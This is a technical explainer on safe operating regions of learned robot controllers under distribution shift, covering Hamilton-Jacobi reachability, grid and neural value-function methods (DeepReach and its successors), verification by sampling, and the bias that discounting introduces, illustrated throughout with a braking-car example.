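# Safe operating regions of learned robot policies under distribution shift

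## What a safe operating region is and what can move it

A robot policy is a rule that turns a robot's state, or sensor readings of that state, into an action. The state is the list of numbers that matter for what happens next, such as position, heading and speed. In a learned policy, the rule is usually a neural network trained on human demonstrations or by trial and error in a simulator. The *safe operating region* of a policy is the set of states from which it avoids failure, under stated assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. Those assumptions rarely match the conditions in which the robot is used. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the conditions of training or certification and the conditions of use. It can move the boundary of the safe operating region or put the robot outside it.

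A safe operating region is a property of the *closed loop* formed by the policy and the physical system. The policy picks an action, the action changes the state, and the new state leads to the next action. A network has no safe region on its own, and the same weights in a heavier car form a different loop with a different region.

A person also has to define what counts as "trouble." *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a framework in which a domain expert first specifies the *failure set*, the states that the robot must never enter. For a mobile robot, these are usually the states in which its body overlaps an obstacle. Everything computed afterwards depends on that choice, so a policy that spills drinks can still be certified as safe if nobody lists a spilled drink as a failure.

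### Clear now, and able to stay clear

Being outside the failure set at this moment guarantees very little. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, separate the states that satisfy a safety constraint now from the states that allow the robot to go on satisfying it. A fast car just short of an obstacle has hit nothing yet, but no action can save it. Roboticists call these inevitable collision states. (The vocabulary is untidy. Yu and colleagues use "safe set" for the states that are clear now, while other authors keep the term for states from which the robot can stay clear.)

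A car braking towards a wall shows the difference in two variables. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through essentially this case. Let the car be at distance d from the wall, moving towards it at speed v, with a maximum deceleration a. Full braking takes v/a seconds, during which the average speed is v/2, so the car covers v²/(2a) before it stops. It can stop in time if

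d > v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 12 m/s, about 43 km/h, needs 12 m to stop on a dry road, where it can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 18 m. If the car is 15 m from the wall at this speed, it can stop with 3 m to spare on the dry road, but on the wet road it will hit the wall at almost 5 m/s even under full braking.

The quantity d − v²/(2a) is thus a better measure of safety than d. It is +3 m on the dry road and −3 m on the wet one. It is a simple example of a value function, which gives the worst future safety margin from a given state. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed to 24 m/s raises the dry stopping distance from 12 m to 48 m.

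### The policy's own region and the maximal safe set

The formula describes what the best possible driver could do. The states from which some controller can avoid failure make up the *maximal safe set*, and a deployed policy can rarely avoid failure from all of them. Suppose the policy learned from passengers who like a smooth ride, and never brakes harder than 3 m/s². It needs 24 m to stop from 12 m/s, so at that speed, 20 m from the wall on a dry road, it crashes the car. Full braking would have stopped the car with 8 m to spare.

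Yu and colleagues state that the region of any single policy lies inside the largest one. Fixing the policy also makes its region easier to compute, as Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) show in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* for motions learned from demonstration. Because there are no actions left to optimise, one can simulate the policy forward from a state and record its smallest clearance from obstacles. The state is in the region if that clearance is zero or more. Vats and colleagues prove that this region contains every set of obstacle-free states that the policy never leaves once inside. The proof assumes a known, deterministic motion that settles at a target away from the obstacles, so a finite simulation is enough.

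A policy's safe operating region can exclude states far from any obstacle, so it may not be just a slightly smaller version of the maximal safe set. Take a policy that holds its speed until it is 10 m from a wall and then brakes at the full 6 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 8.3 m to stop, so it stops in time. At 12 m/s it needs 12 m, so it crashes, whether it starts 20 m or 200 m from the wall.

Rain moves the edge of the maximal safe set from 12 m to 18 m from the wall, but it leaves the gentle policy's edge at 24 m because wet tyres can still deliver 3 m/s². Which edge matters depends on whether anything can overrule the policy. A *safety filter* is a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it when it would take the robot out of the safe set. With a filter, the gentle policy may keep driving at 20 m from the wall. If the car held 12 m/s on a dry road, it could travel another 8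 m, or two-thirds of a second, before the filter had to brake fully. In the rain, it could travel only 2 m, or a sixth of a second. A filter that still assumed a dry road would wait the full 8 m, and the car would hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find these boundaries. Forward analysis takes a set of starting states and computes everywhere the system can go from them. If the car starts between 14 and 16 m from the wall at 12 m/s and brakes fully on a dry road, it stops between 2 and 4 m short, so none of those starts leads to a collision. This result covers only those starts. Backward analysis begins at the failure set and finds the states that lead into it. For the fully braking car, this gives the curve d = v²/12, which anyone can use to check any state, including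 one that nobody thought of beforehand. Forward analysis suits the approval of a system with a known worst-case start, while backward analysis is the useful one for a robot that has to check, while running, whether its present state is safe.

### What a claim of safety can rest on

Two safe regions drawn on the same axes can come with very different guarantees. The strictest guarantee covers every state in the region and every disturbance in an assumed set, within a mathematical model. Derajić's formulation treats the disturbance as an opponent that can react instantly to each control action but cannot anticipate it. A guarantee against that opponent also holds against any opponent with less information, and against random disturbances from the same set.

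If we assume the car's available deceleration can be anything between 4 and 6 m/s², its certified stopping distance from 12 m/s is 18 m. The certificate still holds in rain because the assumed range includes wet roads. It does not hold on ice, where the deceleration drops to 2 m/s² and the car needs 36 m to stop.

Under worst-case reasoning, the car must treat the states between 12 and 18 m as unsafe even on dry days, when it could stop from all of them. In dense crowds, such caution can prevent a robot from doing its task at all. Derajić describes the freezing robot problem, in which a planner that guards against every possible pedestrian movement finds no permissible way forward.

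A weaker guarantee covers a stated fraction of draws from a distribution. This form is often natural when the dynamics are random, because a starting state then no longer determines a unique future, as *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. Suppose the car always begins braking 15 m from the wall at 12 m/s, in a town where the road is dry on 95% of days. Full braking succeeds on 95% of days. In a town where it rains two days in five, the figure drops to 60%, though only the mix of wet and dry roads has changed. The 18 m worst-case certificate holds in both towns because it covers both kinds of road, but a statistical bound computed from trials in the drier town does not carry over to the wetter one.

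Testing alone supports the weakest claim. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on checking autonomous systems, covers falsification (the deliberate search for a failing case) and failure probability estimation separately from formal reachability. Falsification scales to realistic robots and needs few assumptions about them, but as Manganaris and colleagues point out, a search that finds no failure does not show that none exists.

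Many learned safety boundaries belong in this last group, however good their training data. Derajić warns that a network can closely imitate exact reachability solutions and still get the sign wrong near the boundary, where a tiny error labels a state as safe when failure is already unavoidable. Low error on sampled states does not guarantee accuracy between the samples or outside the training distribution, so even a well-tested boundary remains an estimate until someone verifies it separately.

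### What can shift

A claim that a policy is robust to distribution shift is incomplete unless it names what shifted. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of a robot's interaction with the world into five parts that can each change: the starting state, how a state produces an observation, how the implemented policy produces an action, how the state then evolves, and the reward. Once a policy has finished learning, the reward no longer affects what happens, so the failure set, which a safety analysis takes as a separate input, should replace it as the fifth part.

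A change in starting states does not move the boundary. If the car begins braking at 14 m/s instead of 12, it needs 16.3 m on the dry road, so 15 m is no longer enough. A backward computation still correctly labels this state unsafe. But the assumption about where runs begin fails, and so does any forward proof or statistical bound that relied on it.

Changes in dynamics or disturbances, such as a wet road, worn brakes or a heavy load, move the boundary of the safe region. A worst-case certificate assumes a particular model and disturbance set, and it remains valid under exactly the changes they include.

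A change in observations affects safety through the policy's actions. Suppose the distance sensor reads 4 m too long and the policy brakes fully once the reading falls to 13 m. The car then starts braking at a true distance of 9 m, and if it is traveling at 12 m/s, it hits the wall at 6 m/s. The maximal safe set, defined over true distances, is unchanged because the brakes work as well as before. But the policy's own safe region has shrunk, because its analysis assumed that the policy sees the true state or a reading within a known error.

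The implementation can also change, even when the trained weights do not. Wibowo and colleagues list reduced numerical precision, network pruning and different hardware as examples. If slower hardware delays the brake command by 0.3 seconds, the car travels another 3.6 m and needs 15.6 m to stop, so the car at 15 m can no longer stop in time. This breaks the assumption that the system on the road is the one that was analysed. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for comparison tested this kind of change or a change in the observation mechanism.

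Obstacles can also move the safe operating region. A van parked 4 m in front of the wall reduces the available room from 15 m to 11 m, and a certificate for the wall alone does not cover the van. A robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves faces this problem constantly. Derajić therefore has to assume that obstacles the robot has not yet seen are still far enough away for it to avoid them once they appear. In fog with 10 m of visibility, a car on a dry road satisfies that assumption at 10 m/s but violates it at 12 m/s. Even when the assumption holds, a newly revealed obstacle can be a problem when combined with a known one, because a manoeuvre that avoids one may not avoid the other.

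Shifts can also mask one another. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. After the shift, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera is mirrored. It observes "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so a monitor that checks only the observations made before the agent moves would detect no change.

Tests of robot arms show that a policy can withstand one kind of shift and fail under another. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a simulated benchmark for vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It varies the camera, the robot's starting configuration, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that changes in lighting,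 background and noise each lower the success rate of a policy named w²VLA by less than 2 percentage points, while a changed camera pose lowers it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%. Across the six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), average success was 58.26% under camera changes and 60.35% under changes to the robot, while changes in lighting had little effect.

Not every system is weak to camera changes. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) reports 94.4% success under camera changes and 95.8% overall for a system that uses a demonstration video to determine how to do each step but locates the objects in its own images. All these figures measure task completion. An arm that fails to pick up a cup has not necessarily entered a failure set, so the figures are better evidence of which shifts disturb a policy than of how dangerous the result is.

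Averages can also hide a boundary that moves in both directions. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ran 80 household episodes twice for each condition, once clean and once perturbed. Under the mildest lighting change, 7 successes became failures and 6 failures became successes. The total fell by only one, although 13 outcomes changed, some perhaps by chance. The effect was much more one-sided under the largest change to the robot's starting position, where 24 successes became failures and 3 failures became successes, so the total fell from 59 to 38.

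## Computing the boundary exactly with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the boundary of the maximal safe set across the whole state space, given equations for the robot's motion and bounds on the disturbances it may face. It is named after the type of partial differential equation it solves. Trials, by contrast, show only how a policy performed from the states tested. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists aircraft auto-landing, aerial refuelling and quadrotor flight among the applications of reachability.

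### A game against the worst disturbance

The method treats safety as a game between two players. The controller chooses an input u, such as braking or steering, and tries to keep the state x out of the failure set. The disturbance chooses w, which might represent wind, tyre grip or another driver, and tries to push the state into that set. Both u and w must stay within fixed limits, and together with the current state they determine the state's rate of change, ẋ = f(x, u, w).

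Bansal and colleagues let the disturbance react at once to the controller's input but not foresee it. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, chose this arrangement because any advantage it gives the disturbance can only enlarge the computed unsafe region. This makes the analysis somewhat pessimistic. It treats an unknown but constant quantity, such as a payload's weight, as one that can change at any moment, so the robot must be safe even if the weight changes halfway through a turn.

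Whether the robot fails is a yes-or-no matter, which is awkward to compute with, so the method gives each run a score. Let g(x) be the signed distance from the state to the failure set, positive outside the set and negative inside. The score is the smallest g during the run. The value function is the score when both players do as well as they can:

V(x, τ) = min over γ, max over u, of the smallest g(x(s)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ τ.

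Here τ is how far ahead the analysis looks, and γ is the disturbance's strategy, a rule for answering the controller's inputs so far. If V is positive, the controller can avoid failure for the next τ seconds whatever the disturbance does. The states where V is zero or less form the *backward reachable tube*, from which the disturbance can force a failure at some point within τ seconds. (A backward reachable *set* covers failure at one exact time only. For collisions that is not enough, because a drone that flew through a wall and came out on the far side before time ran out would count as safe.)

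One alternative is to compute the time until the disturbance can force a failure. Mitchell and colleagues object that this function has the same value at every safe state, so a safe robot cannot use it to tell how near the boundary is or which input leads away from it.

### The equation and its two branches

Trying every pair of strategies is hopeless. Dynamic programming replaces that search with a condition that V must satisfy at each state separately. The main ingredient is the Hamiltonian,

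H(x, p) = max over u, min over w, of p · f(x, u, w),

where p is the gradient of V, the list of how fast V changes with each state variable. The product p · f is the rate at which the margin rises or falls as the robot moves. The controller makes this rate as high as it can, and the disturbance makes it as low as it can.

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write the full condition as

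max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g(x) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = g(x).

This is a *variational inequality*. Neither term in the braces can be positive, and at every state at least one of them is zero. (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, use clock time instead of time remaining, which flips the signs and turns the maximum into a minimum.)

The second term, V − g, is the obstacle branch. It keeps V from exceeding g, since the robot's smallest distance from the obstacle over the next few seconds cannot be greater than its current distance. Where this term is zero, the robot is already at its closest, and the controller can keep it from getting any closer.

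The first term, the differential branch, is zero wherever the worst moment still lies ahead, because the predicted closest approach stays the same there as long as both players play optimally. Once the horizon is so long that V no longer changes with τ, this branch reduces to H = 0.

### The braking car, solved

The car's state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. Distance changes at the rate −v and speed at the rate −u, where the controller can choose any deceleration u from 0 to a. Failure means d ≤ 0, so g is simply d. For any horizon longer than the stopping time, the solution is the margin from the background section:

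V = d − v²/(2a).

Moving the car 1 m farther from the wall adds 1 m to V, while extra speed reduces V at the rate v/a. The gradient is therefore (1, −v/a), and

p · f = −v + (v/a)u.

Full braking, u = a, maximizes this expression and gives −v + v = 0. H is therefore zero, as the differential branch requires. The obstacle branch also holds, because V is d minus the stopping distance, which never exceeds d and equals it only when the car is stopped. Setting V to zero gives the boundary found earlier, d = v²/(2a), which is 12 m at 12 m/s on a dry road.

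A poorer choice of input reduces the margin quickly. At 12 m/s on the dry road, coasting reduces it by 12 m per second, and braking at 3 m/s² by 6 m per second.

Now let the disturbance set the available deceleration anywhere between 4 and 6 m/s², while the controller sets the fraction of it to use. The disturbance is always most harmful at 4 m/s², so V becomes d − v²/8, which gives the 18 m worst-case boundary from the background section. If the road is dry, V increases under full braking.

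The boundary also depends on the horizon. In one second of full braking on the dry road, the car covers 9 m, so a one-second horizon puts the boundary at 9 m. A car 10 m from the wall then has a positive value, even though it hits the wall just after the horizon ends. The car takes two seconds and 12 m to stop, so any horizon of two seconds or more puts the boundary at 12 m.

### Solving the equation on a grid: Air3D

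Few robots have a formula like this, so engineers usually compute V numerically. In a standard test problem, now known as Air3D, two aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, and each can only turn. The evader is the controller, the pursuer is the disturbance, and failure means coming within a set distance of each other. Only relative position and heading matter, so the state has three variables: how far the pursuer is ahead of the evader (x₁), how far it is to the side (x₂), and the difference between their headings (x₃).

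In Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, both aircraft fly at speed 5, turn at a rate of at most 1, and collide within a distance of 5. The Hamiltonian is then

H = 5p₁(cos x₃ − 1) + 5p₂ sin x₃ + |p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − |p₃|.

The first absolute value comes from the evader's best turn and the second from the pursuer's. Each aircraft turns as hard as it can, and the sign of the expression inside its absolute value determines the direction of the turn.

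Mitchell and colleagues solve the problem with a *level-set method*. The solver lays a grid over the three variables and stores one value at each point. To begin with, this is g, the distance between the aircraft minus 5. The solver then works backwards in time:

1. At each grid point, it estimates the slope of V along each axis twice, once from the neighbours on one side and once from those on the other.
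2. It puts the average of the two slopes into the Hamiltonian, and adds a small smoothing term to stop numerical ripples from growing.
3. It updates the stored value to V + Δt · min(0, H), where Δt is a short time step.
4. It repeats the process until the surface V = 0 stops moving.

The min(0, H) in the third step has the same effect as the obstacle branch. It allows V to decrease but never increase, so a path that has once come too close still counts as unsafe even if it later moves away.

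The solver needs two slopes because V has no single gradient in states where turning left and turning right are equally good. The equation therefore has no solution in the ordinary sense, so the method approximates the *viscosity solution*, a generalised solution that is continuous and equals the value of the game. Too large a smoothing term rounds off sharp corners of the unsafe region, and too small a one makes the computation unstable.

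In Air3D, the unsafe region bulges ahead of the evader and stops growing after about 2.6 time units. A. W. Merz had analysed the same game in 1972, so Mitchell could compare the result with nearly 240,000 exact points on the boundary. With about 160 grid points along the longest side, the average error was 0.0019 and the largest was 0.21, a little more than one grid cell. If the collision distance of 5 represents the five nautical miles that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft, the largest error is about a fifth of a nautical mile.

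That error can have either sign. The scheme is designed to be accurate rather than conservative, so even "exact" reachability can label unsafe states near the boundary as safe. A designer who wants a strict guarantee has to add a margin, but most problems have no exact points from which to calculate its width.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the model on about 1,600 cases using real traffic data from the Oakland control centre. Using precomputed regions, they detected every potential conflict, with three false alarms.

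### What the grid costs

Givens and colleagues solve Air3D with 81 grid points per dimension, which makes 81³ = 531,441 values, or about 2 megabytes at four bytes each. Describing the same two aircraft by their separate positions and headings takes six variables, so the grid needs 81⁶ values, about 2.8 × 10¹¹, which take up more than a terabyte. A quadrotor model with 13 variables would need about 6 × 10²⁴ values.

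Computing time grows faster than memory as the grid gets finer, because the time step must also shrink so that nothing moves much more than one cell per step. Halving the spacing in three dimensions means eight times as many points and twice as many steps, or 16 times the work. Mitchell describes a much faster method that updates only the points within a few cells of the boundary, but it leaves no usable values elsewhere, and some safety controllers need those.

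In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could explore problems with up to three dimensions interactively, and four or five dimensions were slow but feasible. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) reached six by processing grid points in parallel and not storing intermediate results for the whole grid. They consider six the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. If the solver keeps an old and a new copy of V at four bytes per value, a six-dimensional grid on such a computer can have only about 40 points per dimension.

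A robot that discovers obstacles as it moves must also recompute V repeatedly, because each new observation changes the failure set. Derajić judges that this takes too much computation to do online. Both difficulties have led researchers to approximate V with neural networks instead of a grid.

### Splitting the problem into smaller ones

For some systems, the reachability problem can be solved in pieces. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) divides the state into overlapping groups of variables, each of which evolves independently of the variables outside it. For a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer, east-west position and heading form one group, and north-south position and heading form the other.

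Suppose this car must not be inside a square block at a given moment. It is inside only if it is within both the block's east-west and north-south extents, so staying out of either is enough. Two separate 2D computations therefore give the exact answer. With 251 points per dimension, the full computation took Chen and colleagues about 80 minutes and the split one about 30 seconds. They also handled a ten-variable quadrotor model.

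Splitting can go wrong when the robot has to avoid two things with the same control. For example, the braking car might be 15 m from the wall at 12 m/s on a dry road, with a loaded lorry 2 m behind it travelling at the same speed and starting to brake at 4 m/s². The car can avoid either hazard on its own, because it can stop in 12 m to avoid the wall, or brake no harder than the lorry to keep the gap from closing. But it cannot avoid both. The lorry needs 18 m to stop, so the car must travel at least 16 m to stay clear of it, and the wall is 15 m away.

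Each small problem has a solution, but the two solutions require different pressures on the same brake pedal, so simply combining them labels the state safe even though a crash is certain. Researchers call such states *leaking corners*. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) proves a condition that holds wherever a leaking corner occurs and uses it to correct the value function locally, which preserves most of the computation time saved by splitting the problem.

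Splitting can also discard timing information. A steered car may be bound to cross the block's east-west extent at one moment and its north-south extent at another, without ever being inside the block. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the pieces separately for each moment, then merge the results over the whole horizon. The merged region is exact if the unsafe set is non-empty at every moment. Otherwise it can miss unsafe states. With disturbances, the split computation can still work in many cases, but it may classify some safe states as unsafe.

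If the dynamics do not split, the analyst can leave out some variables and let the disturbance control them, as Mitchell and Tomlin do. The result is cautious, sometimes excessively so. Suppose the braking-car analysis leaves out speed and lets the disturbance choose any value up to 12 m/s at every instant. Braking then has no effect, and the analysis classifies every position within 24 m of the wall as unsafe over a two-second horizon, or within 120 m over ten seconds.

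### What the result guarantees

The solution provides a safety controller as well as a region. At each state, the controller applies the input that achieves the maximum in the Hamiltonian. From any state with positive V, it keeps the robot out of the failure set for the whole horizon, or indefinitely if V has stopped changing with τ. Another policy can control the robot inside the region, provided that the safety controller takes over at the boundary. A safety filter performs this switch. The guarantee holds for the modelled dynamics and for disturbances within the assumed limits, apart from numerical error.

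The safety guarantee does not cover a neural policy running without a safety filter. The gentle policy from the background section crashes the car from a state where V is +8 m. Givens and colleagues measured the same kind of failure in Air3D. They started each run from a state that the grid solution had verified as safe, meaning that the evader could escape, and had the evader fly straight ahead. Without a safety filter, 17.8% of runs ended in a collision when the pursuer always turned towards the evader, and 21.5% did when the pursuer followed a learned worst-case strategy.

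## Learning the value function when a grid is too large

A neural network can replace the grid by taking a state and a horizon as inputs and returning an estimate of V. Its number of weights does not depend on how finely one samples the state space. Researchers train such networks in two main ways, both of which leave errors of unknown size in the estimate. One uses the variational inequality as the training signal, which requires equations for the robot's motion. The other is reinforcement learning, which needs only examples of how one state leads to the next.

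### DeepReach: training on the equation itself

For a system with nine variables, nobody has a table of correct values to train on. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, got round this by using the fact that a wrong V generally violates the variational inequality. One can measure the violation at any state by differentiating the network and calculating

R = max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g(x) }.

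This quantity is the *residual*, and for the true value function it is zero everywhere. Training has four steps:

1. The network learns to output g(x) at a horizon of zero, where that is the right answer.
2. The program draws 65,000 states evenly from the state space, with horizons up to a current maximum.
3. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which adds the size of R to a penalty for any difference between V and g at a horizon of zero.
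4. It repeats the sampling and adjustment 100,000 times while slowly raising the maximum horizon.

Increasing the horizon during training gives the network a curriculum that runs backwards in time. The value for a long horizon depends on the values for slightly shorter ones, so the network should learn the shorter ones accurately first. For the braking car, the learned boundary would start at the wall and move outwards as the horizon grows.

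The penalty at a horizon of zero is necessary because the equation alone also has wrong solutions. If V is −1 m everywhere, all its slopes are zero, so the first term of R is zero. The second term is negative wherever the car is short of the wall. The residual is then zero throughout, even though the network classifies every state as unsafe.

Bansal and Tomlin built the network from sine functions. The more common ReLU units produce a surface of flat pieces whose slopes jump from one piece to the next, and both the residual and the safety controller depend on those slopes. On Air3D, the pursuit game from the previous section, networks with ReLU and other standard units had errors about ten times as large.

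DeepReach took about 16 hours to learn the three-variable version of Air3D and 17 hours to learn the six-variable version. A grid with 81 points per variable would need more than a terabyte for the six-variable version, while DeepReach's network has well under a million weights. Bansal and Tomlin also added a second evader, for nine variables in total. They found states from which the pursuer can force the two evaders into each other, even though those states appear safe when each pair of vehicles is analyzed separately. They suspect that many robots have value functions simpler than their number of variables suggests, but they do not expect the method to overcome the difficulty of extra dimensions in general.

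### Why a small residual is not enough

On three-variable Air3D, DeepReach misclassified 0.43% of the volume. Without a reference solution, a designer sees only the training loss, which can be misleading.

Suppose a network for the braking car outputs a value 1 m too high everywhere, d − v²/12 + 1. Adding a constant doesn't change the slopes, so the first term of the residual R is still zero. The second term is 1 − v²/12, which is negative above 3.5 m/s, so R is zero at those speeds. If the training speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 30 m/s, R is zero for 88% of the samples and averages about 0.08. Yet the boundary is 1 m too close to the wall at every speed above 3.5 m/s. For a car moving at 12 m/s, 11.5 m from the wall, the network gives a margin of +0.5 m, but the car will hit the wall at about 2.4 m/s even under full braking.

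The residual measures whether neighbouring values are consistent, so an error in one small region can spread to the rest of the state space without raising the residual there. Averaging the residual hides the region where the error began, particularly in high dimensions, where few random samples land in any given thin layer of states. The safety controller can make the problem worse because it steers towards states with high estimated values, including those the network has overestimated.

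### Raising the level that counts as safe

If the estimates may be too high, one remedy is to demand more than zero. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, choose the required level, δ, by testing the network against its own controller. At each state, this *induced controller* applies the input that the learned value function rates best. If the network calls a state safe, its controller should be able to keep the robot safe from there. The procedure is as follows:

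1. Draw N states at random from the region where the learned value exceeds δ. In the first round, this is the whole state space.
2. Simulate the induced controller from each state for the full horizon.
3. If any run fails, raise δ to the highest learned value among the failed starting states, and draw a new batch.
4. Stop when a whole batch produces no failures.

The network that overestimates values by 1 m assigns failed states values of up to 1 m. The procedure therefore raises δ to almost 1 m, which moves the boundary at 12 m/s back to almost 12 m.

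With batches of 75,683 states, Lin and Bansal could state with near certainty (a failure chance of 10⁻¹⁶) that at most 0.1% of the retained region is unsafe. The procedure usually finished within three or four rounds. For three cars avoiding one another, a nine-variable problem, it removed 26% of the learned safe set. In a further million states from the remaining set, the violation rate was five in a million.

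Because the level rises everywhere, an error in one place removes good states elsewhere. Lin and Bansal showed this by stopping the training of a network for a single steered car early. The network's errors clustered around one heading, but the correction shrank the safe set at every heading. When they grouped states by predicted error and corrected each group separately, the safe set was 35% larger.

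A single rare failure in the sample can also set the level for the whole region. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) therefore allows some failures in exchange for a weaker guarantee. On the three-car problem, lowering the guaranteed safe fraction from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the certified volume from 56% to 81% of the state space. Lin and Bansal also retrained networks on the simulated outcomes. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, the original network yielded no region that was 99.99% safe, while the retrained network yielded one covering 19% of the state space.

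The 0.1% in the 2022 bound is a fraction of the retained region's volume, since states are drawn uniformly from that region, and not the fraction of trips that end in a crash. A robot visits some states far more often than others, so it may fail on most trips if its usual route crosses the unsafe 0.1%. The 2023 version lets the designer sample from another distribution over the region, and the bound then applies to that distribution.

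The bound also assumes that the simulator matches the robot, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. As with exact reachability, the bound covers a deployed policy only if a safety filter hands over to the induced controller. But if the filter waits until the robot reaches the boundary, the induced controller always starts from a thin layer of states that uniform sampling almost never tests, so a high failure rate there would barely affect the 0.1%.

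### Giving the network firmer anchors

This kind of correction removes less of the region when the network is more accurate. Researchers therefore compare training methods by *verified volume*, the share of the state space that remains in the region after the correction.

Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed one source of error by changing what the network represents. They write

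V(x, τ) = g(x) + τ · O(x, τ),

where O is the network's output. At a horizon of zero, the second term vanishes and V equals g whatever the network does. The penalty at that horizon is no longer needed, and neither is the awkward choice of how heavily to weight it against the residual.

At a 99.99% safety level, the change raised the average verified volume from 41.4% to 61.1% for a bicycle-like robot among obstacles, from 0.4% to 33.4% for a rocket landing, and from 62.3% to 68.6% for several aircraft avoiding one another. Singh and colleagues also tried adding the network's output to g without the factor τ, which makes learning easier but does not force V to equal g at the start. For the robot among obstacles, this version did worse than DeepReach, at 35.4%, so the exact starting condition seems to account for the improvement there.

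A network that starts correctly can still go wrong at longer horizons. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) therefore supplies approximate values there as well. It computes them with *model predictive control*, which tries many sequences of actions in a model of the robot and keeps the best one. The smallest clearance along that run is a margin the robot can achieve, so the true V must be at least as high. Training combines these values with the residual. The method does not cover disturbances, because a search over the robot's own actions cannot determine what the worst gust of wind would do.

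*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) handles disturbances without needing the network's slopes. In many robot models, the best input is always at one of its limits, so the program simulates one short step with the input at each limit and compares the values of the two resulting states. For the car at 12 m/s, 15 m from the wall on a dry road, the margin is 1.8 m after a tenth of a second of coasting and still 3 m after the same time at full braking, so braking is better. The program finds the worst disturbance in the same way, and a second network learns to imitate these choices.

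The method also divides the horizon into windows, each with its own networks. It trains the networks for the last window first and corrects them against simulated runs, giving extra weight to false-safe errors. It then freezes them and uses their values as the starting condition for the preceding window, so later training doesn't disturb values that are already correct.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on a 13-variable quadrotor that had to fly through a gate while staying within speed limits. They verified 3.65% of the state space. The share is small largely because gravity makes most random starts break the vertical speed limit. Neither the earlier method with model predictive control nor a reinforcement-learning baseline verified any of the state space.

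In a task where two cars had to pass a stranded vehicle, the new method's controller succeeded in 99.71% of runs from ordinary traffic positions, compared with 2.5% for the earlier method. The two methods were almost equally accurate on systems with 40 and 80 variables. With 40 variables, the false-safe rate was 2.3% for the new method, 2.6% for the earlier one and 23.3% for reinforcement learning. Those systems split into small independent problems, so exact answers are available for comparison, but real robot systems may not split as easily. Good results on one task are also weak evidence about another, since the earlier method did well on these systems but verified nothing on the 13-variable quadrotor.

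Restricting the choice to extreme inputs introduces an error, because with discrete time steps the best input can lie between the limits. When there is no disturbance, the error is on the cautious side, and it disappears as the steps get shorter. In the two-car task, success was above 99.9% with steps of 0.125 or 0.15 seconds but fell to 79% with steps of 0.3 seconds.

### What discounting does to the boundary

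Reinforcement learning estimates V from individual steps, so it can use a simulator whose equations are unknown. Its starting point is the *safety Bellman equation*,

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(x′) },

where x′ is the state one step after x under input u. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one still to come, whichever is smaller.

A learning program repeatedly replaces its estimate of the left side of the equation above with the right side. This process is called temporal-difference learning. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) explains that it is guaranteed to converge only if each update is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two candidate functions closer together. Updates based on this equation are not contractions. A constant V of −1 m satisfies the equation, as it did the residual, so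 no number of updates would correct the mistake.

In 2019, Fisac and colleagues obtained a contraction by mixing in the present margin:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(x′) }.

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, interpret it as the probability that the run continues for another step. A run that stops early is scored on its margin at that moment, and a car still short of the wall has a positive margin. The discounted value is therefore never lower than the true one, and it can label states as safe where failure is unavoidable.

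The error depends strongly on γ. For the car at 12 m/s on a dry road, the true boundary is 12 m from the wall. With 0.1 s time steps, the discounted equation puts it at 6.3 m when γ is 0.9, 11.2 m when γ is 0.99 and 11.9 m when γ is 0.999. With γ at 0.9, a car 8 m from the wall is therefore classed as safe, although it will crash at almost 7 m/s. Even a perfectly trained network would make these errors, because they come from the equation itself.

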